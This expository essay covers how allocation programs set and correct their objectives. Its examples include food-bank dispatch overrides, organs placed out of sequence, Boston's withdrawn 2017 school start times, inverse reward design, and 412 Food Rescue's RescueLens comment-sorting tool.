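The pantry formula can be used to work out how often overrides must be justified. Suppose again that λ is 0.01, so that pantry A scores 0.10 and pantry B scores 0.50, or −0.30 if B's freezer has failed. Diverting the van to A gains 0.40 when the freezer has failed and loses 0.40 when it is working, so overrides improve the total only if more than half of them are justified. Imagine 100 deliveries with ten failed freezers. A dispatcher who catches eight of the failures gains 3.2 points, but she loses 4.8 if she also diverts 12 vans when B's freezer is working because A is easier to reach. The charity would hear about the eight loads of meat she saved but would be much less likely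 to hear about the 12 unjustified diversions.

Software can also misinterpret how people respond to its suggestions. Stanford News' *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* describes MealConnect, Feeding America's platform for unexpected donations. The program ranked nearby pantries and other agencies, and a food bank emailed them one at a time to offer the donation. Each had 90 minutes to reply, and after four rejections the offers stopped. Nearly a quarter of these donations went to waste.

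Small agencies often missed offers because nobody was free to check the messages or they had no way to collect the food. The ranking then gave agencies that had been slow to answer fewer offers, even if they were short of staff rather than uninterested. In the researchers' redesign, several agencies receive an offer at the same time and have 45 minutes to answer, and the ranking is used only to choose between those that accept. Simulations showed less waste and a fairer distribution. Feeding America adopted some of the changes, including the shorter wait.

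### Organs placed out of sequence

Overrides are more controversial when they affect patients. In the United States, a program ranks the compatible patients for each organ from a deceased donor, and a local organ procurement organisation offers the organ to their hospitals in that order. Hospitals may decline. The organisation's staff place an organ out of sequence when they skip the next patients in line and offer it to somebody further down.

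The case for allowing this rests on time and local knowledge. Organs deteriorate outside the body, and every refusal uses up some of the time left. After a long series of refusals, an experienced coordinator may know which hospital takes kidneys of this kind and answers quickly. Federal regulations provide for cases where following the list to the end would waste an organ, by allowing a hospital to transplant it into any medically suitable patient.

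The case against letting staff place organs out of sequence is that nobody can easily tell whether a particular organ would have gone unused. Suppose staff place 100 kidneys out of sequence, and 30 of them would otherwise have been thrown away. Thirty more people get a transplant, but the other 70 kidneys go to patients lower on the list instead of patients who were entitled to them and whose hospitals would have accepted. A count of transplants shows the gain of 30 and no loss, because each of the 70 still went to somebody. An organisation that regulators judge by the number of organs it places would therefore have a strong reason to skip patients frequently and early in the process.

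The 70 patients who lost out would probably never know. They did not bid, refuse or take part in a meeting, and the people who made the decision were not harmed by it. Skipping may also favour hospitals that respond fast and accept difficult organs, so a patient's chances would depend more on where they had registered. These objections are serious even if every coordinator acts in good faith.

Records could show which kind of case is more common. Skipping patients is much easier to defend after 200 refusals, when the kidney has been outside the body for 20 hours, than after the first three. Regulators would also want to know whether the organisations that skip patients most often have fewer unused organs. If they do not, the skipped patients seem to have lost their places without any benefit to others.

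Concern about the practice also motivated the higher weight on ease of placement in the lung score. This moves some of the coordinators' reasoning into the formula, where everyone can see it. But the higher weight applies to every lung, including those that would have been easy to place, whereas a coordinator can reserve the shortcut for an organ that is about to be lost.

A narrower remedy would be for hospitals to state in advance which organs they would refuse for which patients. The program could then skip those patients without anyone having to guess what their hospitals would decide, and patients whose hospitals wanted the organ would keep their place.

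### When delegated choice beats a central rule

Delegation is most useful when participants know something important that changes faster than a central office could record it, such as a food bank's stock. A household's long-term poverty fits this description less clearly, since Indonesia's formula assessed it about as well as neighbours did, as long as the formula's data were fresh.

The people choosing also need a reason to be honest. A food bank that exaggerates its desire for cereal has to spend shares on it. Entrepreneurs who praised their cousins lost nothing by doing so until Hussam and colleagues introduced a bonus for honest reports. If a false claim takes something from others and the person making it loses nothing, a central rule is safer unless somebody can check the claim.

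Participants make their choices within priorities that someone has to set first. If Feeding America had handed out shares in proportion to fundraising, the auctions would have run just as smoothly but sent the food to the wrong places. The Indonesian meetings are an exception because residents also set the priorities. A government should delegate that decision only if it is willing to accept the residents' definition of poverty.

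Prendergast adds that artificial currencies are rare because they depend on participants staying in the system and goods arriving often. Food banks take part indefinitely, and over a million pounds of food arrives every day, so a food bank that is outbid for one load can save its shares for the next. A family choosing a primary school has no comparable second chance, and a patient who misses a kidney may die before another is available.

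Finally, everyone needs to be able to take part. Food banks with only a few employees could use the Choice System because it had sealed bids, credit and a two-hour notice period, while a 90-minute deadline shut out pantries that had nobody at the desk. Allocating by a central rule requires less of participants, which is an advantage where the neediest have the least time to choose.

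## Finding and correcting mistakes in the objective

A central rule requires little effort from the people it serves, but a mistake in its objective affects all of them at once. Designers may not notice the mistake until people see what the rule would do to them. This happened in Boston in December 2017, when the school district announced new start times for most of its schools and withdrew them about two weeks later.

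### Boston's school start times

Boston staggers its school start times so that one bus can serve several schools each morning. The times had barely changed since 1990. About 74% of high school students started before 8 a.m., although medical research links early starts to poor health and lower grades in teenagers. Elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods than in poorer ones. In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe the program they built to choose new times for all 125 schools.

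The district began consulting people in 2016. In a survey, parents and staff scored every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled the answers so that each person's favourite time counted as 1 and least favourite as 0, and gave parents' answers twice the weight of staff answers. People tended to prefer starts between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely even within a single school. Each extra point of average satisfaction could require dozens more buses. The district therefore gave up on maximising satisfaction and turned to broader aims that people seemed to share.

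The program's objective was a weighted sum, and district officials set the weights. It had four main aims:

- let more high school students start after 8 a.m.;
- let fewer elementary students finish after 4 p.m.;
- give priority to schools with many special education students;
- save money on buses and spend it in classrooms.

The district also wanted to achieve these aims equitably. The school committee approved the change unanimously on 6 December, according to Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*.

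| | Existing times | Proposed times |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8 a.m. | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 10% | just under half |
| Latino elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 27% | just under half |
| Black elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 31% | just under half |

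The first two rows come from the designers' paper and show large gains on the stated aims. The other figures come from Superintendent Tommy Chang, who used them to argue that the plan was fair (GBH, *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students*, 2017). The plan did treat the three groups alike, but by giving more children in every group an early start.

WBUR (2017) reported that 105 Boston schools would get new start times and that some elementary schools would start at 7:15. Some children would have finished at 1:15. Many families faced a start two hours earlier and worried about their jobs and the cost of after-school care, according to Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times*. One father called the plan a "fait accompli" in WBUR's *BPS Reschedules Start Times, Parents Push Back* (2017). The district suggested after-school programmes,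 letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but it did not offer to reconsider any individual school's time. An online petition gathered more than 8,000 signatures, according to Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All*.

On 22 December, Chang withdrew the new times. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he said that they had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

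### Was the objective wrong or disputed?

An objective is wrong if the people who set it would change it once they understood its results. Designers can correct it by finding out what those people meant. An objective is disputed if the people who set it would still keep it but other people affected by it would not. Somebody then has to decide whose view should count.

Chang comes close to admitting in the letter that Boston's objective was wrong, because none of its four main aims limited how far a school's start time could move. Bertsimas and colleagues list a penalty for such changes among the options they explored with the district, so the program could have handled one. The aims also relied on cut-offs. A school day that ends at 1:15 satisfies "not after 4 p.m." just as well as one that ends at 3:00, but a working parent would not see them as equal.

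To add a penalty, the district would have had to choose its form. Moving one school by two hours and moving four schools by 30 minutes both add up to 120 minutes of change, but if the penalty squares each change, the first plan's penalty is four times the second's (14,400 against 3,600). The district would have had to ask families which form was closer to their experience.

The district might have been able to use the survey to spot the problem with 7:15 starts. Officials stopped using the satisfaction score as a general goal because every start time had supporters and critics at every school. But parents who disagree about the best time may still agree about the worst, so the district could have checked for times that most parents at a school rated very low.

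People disagree about whether young children should start school earlier so that teenagers can sleep later, and better data would not settle the disagreement. The Boston Teachers Union welcomed the withdrawal but pointed out that it was bad news for families who wanted later high school starts and for many schools whose day ended after 4:10. Bertsimas and colleagues say the protesting families' concerns can be added to the program as further objectives. That would help with the missing penalty, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give that penalty.

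A Kentucky school district's bus plan is a clearer case of a wrong objective. *AI bus route fail* (2023), a blog post, describes how the district hired a company to reduce its number of bus routes. The company cut them from 730 to 600, and the reported result was a "transportation disaster". The district presumably wanted fewer routes only if the buses still worked.

Delarue and Martin later helped San Francisco choose new start times for 133 schools. Before choosing one, officials could explore thousands of near-optimal schedules and see how much each would disrupt existing routines. The new times took effect in 2021, and most elementary school families and staff who answered a survey approved of them, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the study's publisher. The process probably helped, but California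 was also about to require later starts, which may have made the change easier to accept.

People often notice that a preference is missing only when they see a proposal that ignores it. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested this with a simplified version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and three possible start times. Language models played the stakeholders, each with a hidden formula for what it wanted, and discussed schedules with a program that could optimise them. The conversations found the stakeholder's best schedule 65% of the time. A single exchange found it only 17% of the time, even when the stakeholder tried to explain everything at the start. Real people may be less patient than simulated ones. Each conversation also served only one stakeholder, so the method could correct errors in that stakeholder's objective but not resolve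 disagreements between stakeholders.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

A program can also be designed to allow for mistakes in its own objective (usually called a "reward" in this branch of AI research). *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proposes a program that treats the weights its designers wrote as evidence of what they intended. Designers usually try out their weights on familiar cases, so the weights are probably good for those cases but may be bad for others.

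The method calculates how likely it is that the designers intended any given set of weights:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

- w̃ is the set of weights the designers wrote.
- M is the setting in which they tested those weights, such as a month of past deliveries.
- w is a set of weights they may have intended.
- P(w) is the probability of w before the program considers the written weights, and P(w | w̃, M) is its probability afterwards.
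- φ̃ is the expected total of each feature when the program follows w̃ in M, for example the total need served and the total minutes driven.
- w·φ̃ multiplies each of those totals by its weight in w and adds up the results. It measures how good the program's behaviour was if the designers intended w.
- β measures how reliably designers choose weights that work well in M. If β is zero, the written weights provide no evidence.
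- Z(w) adds up the same exponential term for every set of weights the designers could have written, using the feature totals that each would have produced.
- The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The program scales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the designers tested the pantry formula, need − λ × minutes, on one delivery of tins that could go to either of the original pantries, A or B. They wrote a λ of 0.01, which sent the van to B. They could have written 0.05, which would have sent it to A. The program assigns equal prior probabilities to the designers having intended each value, and β is 5.

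If they intended 0.01, B was worth 0.50 and A 0.10. The formula then gives a probability of e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + e^0.5), or 88%, that they would write the weight that led to B. If they intended 0.05, B was worth −0.70 and A −0.30, and the probability is 12%. The program therefore assigns an 88% probability to 0.01 being the intended weight. After two such deliveries, that probability would be 98%.

### When the tests never included frozen food

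Suppose the formula also has a penalty, κ, for sending frozen food to a pantry without a freezer. The designers set κ to zero. They may have done this deliberately, or they may have overlooked the penalty because their tests only included tins. The program assigns equal probability to 0 and 0.8 as the value they intended. A penalty of 0.8 would cancel all of pantry B's need.

The tests cannot show which value of κ is right. The loads contained no frozen food, so the total penalty was zero whatever the program did. Both values therefore give the same results in the formula, and their probabilities would stay at 50% each even after more tests with loads of tins.

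Then a load of frozen meat arrives. Pantry A has a freezer and pantry B does not. The program now assigns a high probability to λ being 0.01.

| Decision | Score if κ should be 0 | Score if κ should be 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the meat to A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Send the meat to B | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ask, then send it to the better pantry | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

An ordinary program would follow the written objective and send the meat to B. One that uses inverse reward design should ask first, because asking raises the average score by 0.20. It should allocate the meat without asking only if the delay would lower the average score by more than that, for example because the meat is thawing.

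In the original paper, the program avoids outcomes whose value is very uncertain, which here means choosing A. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure in which the program asks its user about such cases. Asking is usually better for an allocation system. A robot can often walk around unfamiliar ground with little loss, but a program that avoids unfamiliar recipients leaves them without food. For example, it might pass over a pantry every time because the pantry stores its frozen food at the church next door.

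The method in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designers implicitly know the true objective and choose weights that come close to achieving it in the test setting. These assumptions would not hold if a charity had copied another charity's weights and never looked at the results. The method also does not suit a disputed objective, because it is designed to infer one intention behind the weights, and Boston's parents, officials and teachers had several.

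### Features the program does not have

Inverse reward design can represent uncertainty only about the weights of features in its model. If the charity's data do not record whether food is frozen, the program cannot distinguish the meat from tins. The model then has no weight κ, so the program sends the meat to B without asking.

Designers can reduce this problem by including more features. *Inverse Reward Design* presents a system that detected and avoided unfamiliar situations described by many features. A charity could give its program every field in the donation record, so that a load marked "frozen" would stand out. However, almost every delivery is new in some way, and dispatchers would soon tire of questions about trivial differences like an unfamiliar brand of soup. The program would still lack facts that nobody records, such as whether a parent can leave work at 1:15.

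### Why some gaps always remain

A complete contingent contract would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because the parties cannot think of every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that an AI system's objective has gaps for similar reasons.

Incomplete contracts still work because people interpret them with the help of laws, customs and shared norms. Suppose a volunteer has instructions to deliver frozen meat to pantry B by 5 p.m. but finds the building locked on a hot day. The instructions don't cover this, but a sensible volunteer would not leave the meat on the doorstep. A program that gives full credit for reaching the address would not penalize leaving it there.

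Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could fill gaps as people do, by drawing on this outside structure. A language model could probably recognise the problem with the meat from a short description. But norms can conflict, as they did in Boston, where one norm was that officials should not upend families' routines without warning and another was that richer neighbourhoods should not keep the best start times. A program may be able to identify both norms but have no authority to choose between them.

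### Sorting volunteers' comments at 412 Food Rescue

Designers cannot fill every gap in advance, so they need to find out which gaps cause trouble. Volunteers at 412 Food Rescue can rate each trip out of four and write a comment. The charity receives more than 1,800 comments a year, more than its staff could keep track of. *RescueLens*, by Raman, Tang and colleagues, describes a tool that sorts the comments with a language model. The charity has used the tool since May 2025.

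RescueLens checks each comment for seven kinds of problem:

- too little food;
- food that somebody else had already collected;
- other trouble with the donor;
- trouble with the recipient;
- outdated contact details;
- faults in the app;
- wrong directions.

It also ranks donors and recipients by how often trips involving them go wrong, so staff can call, for example, a shop that keeps forgetting its collections. It drafts corrections to volunteers' directions as well.

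The paper's abstract reports that the tool finds 96% of real problems (recall) and that 71% of its warnings are correct (precision). In the researchers' sample, about 31% of comments described a problem. At that rate, 1,800 comments would include about 560 that do. The tool would find about 535 of them and miss about 20, and staff would read around 755 flagged comments, about 220 of them false alarms. The researchers favoured recall because staff can discard a false alarm but will never see a problem that the tool misses.

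These estimates are rough. Only about 39 of the 125 comments in the sample described a problem, so one more missed comment would lower recall by more than two percentage points. A table in the same paper gives slightly better figures for detecting any problem, 97.4% recall and 83.3% precision. The charity's donor relations coordinator said that staff can act on about half of the comments the tool reports.

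Concentrating on the worst cases seems worthwhile. Five donors, about 0.5% of the total, accounted for 2.5% of trips but at least a quarter of the complaints in each of four categories.

RescueLens is better at finding wrong facts than wrong weights. A volunteer can correct the data by writing that a pantry was closed, but none of the seven categories covers a volunteer who questions the objective by writing that the pantry already had more bread than it could use. The tool has the same limitation as inverse reward design because it detects only what its designers listed. The designers based the list on 250 randomly chosen comments, which they read until no new categories appeared, and then dropped categories that did not affect what staff did. Reading a new random sample every few months, including comments that the tool did not flag, would show whether the list still fits.

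### Who complains and who stays silent

Volunteers have commented on only about 7% of trips since 2018. RescueLens gets no feedback from recipients or their clients, so it can detect that a pantry was slow to open its door but not that the food was unsuitable. Using the ranking to decide whom to phone is reasonable, but using it to decide who gets less food could penalise pantries for being short-staffed, as MealConnect's ranking did.

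Complaints also give a biased picture of who is worse off. Suppose a new plan harms 1,000 families in a rich area and 2,000 in a poor one. If 20% of the first group and 5% of the second complain, officials will receive 200 complaints from the rich area and 100 from the poor one. A program that used the number of complaints to measure harm would estimate twice as much harm in the rich area, even though half as many families were harmed there. If officials then changed the plan to suit the rich area, its families would learn that complaining works.

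Boston shows signs of this bias. Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates in the district's survey. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had co-signed a newspaper article criticising the district, but he changed his view after meeting the program's designers, who showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all the protesters were white, compared with only about 15% of the district's families. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito adds that families who liked the new times probably paid less attention to them.

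But the photograph is not a reliable guide to who objected. Metro reported that the Boston NAACP and other groups thought the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour. According to the district's own figures, the share of Black elementary students starting before 8 a.m. would rise from 31% to nearly half. An official who dismissed the protests as complaints from privileged families would have missed this.

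Surveys can reach some people who would never protest. *Surprise?* (2023), a student research poster, reports that San Francisco families rated their satisfaction with their new start times at an average of 3.26 out of 5. The average was 3.41 among Asian families and 2.98 among African American families. Counting angry letters might not have revealed this difference. People can ignore surveys too, so a low response rate is a reason to follow up by telephone or in person.

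Other people cannot complain because they never learn that they have lost anything. The same is true of patients who are skipped when organs are placed out of sequence. Complaints therefore reveal bad deliveries much more often than missed ones.

### Learning from appeals

A successful appeal is better evidence of a mistake than a complaint, because somebody has examined the facts and decided that the original decision was wrong. But people still choose whether to appeal, and appealing takes time and confidence.

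Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 people appeal and 25 of them win. This doesn't show how many of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, because nobody appealed the other 950. To find out, the designers could review a random 100 of those 950. If four were wrong, they could estimate that there were about 38 mistakes among the 950, more than the 25 found through appeals. The reviewers could also check whether the mistakes mainly affected people who rarely appeal.

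The next step depends on the kind of mistake. If a pantry's opening hours are wrong, staff can correct them the same day. If several cases depend on a fact the program lacks, such as freezer space, designers can add a feature and test it on past deliveries. They should be slower to change a weight, because a new weight that satisfies the people who appealed may take food from others who have not heard about the change.

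For disputed weights, Ito suggests deliberative polling, in which a statistically representative group of residents discusses a policy over several days. In Boston, such a group would have included parents of teenagers who stood to gain from later starts and parents of young children who stood to lose. Its members could have seen a 7:15 start on the proposed schedule before the district announced the schedule publicly.
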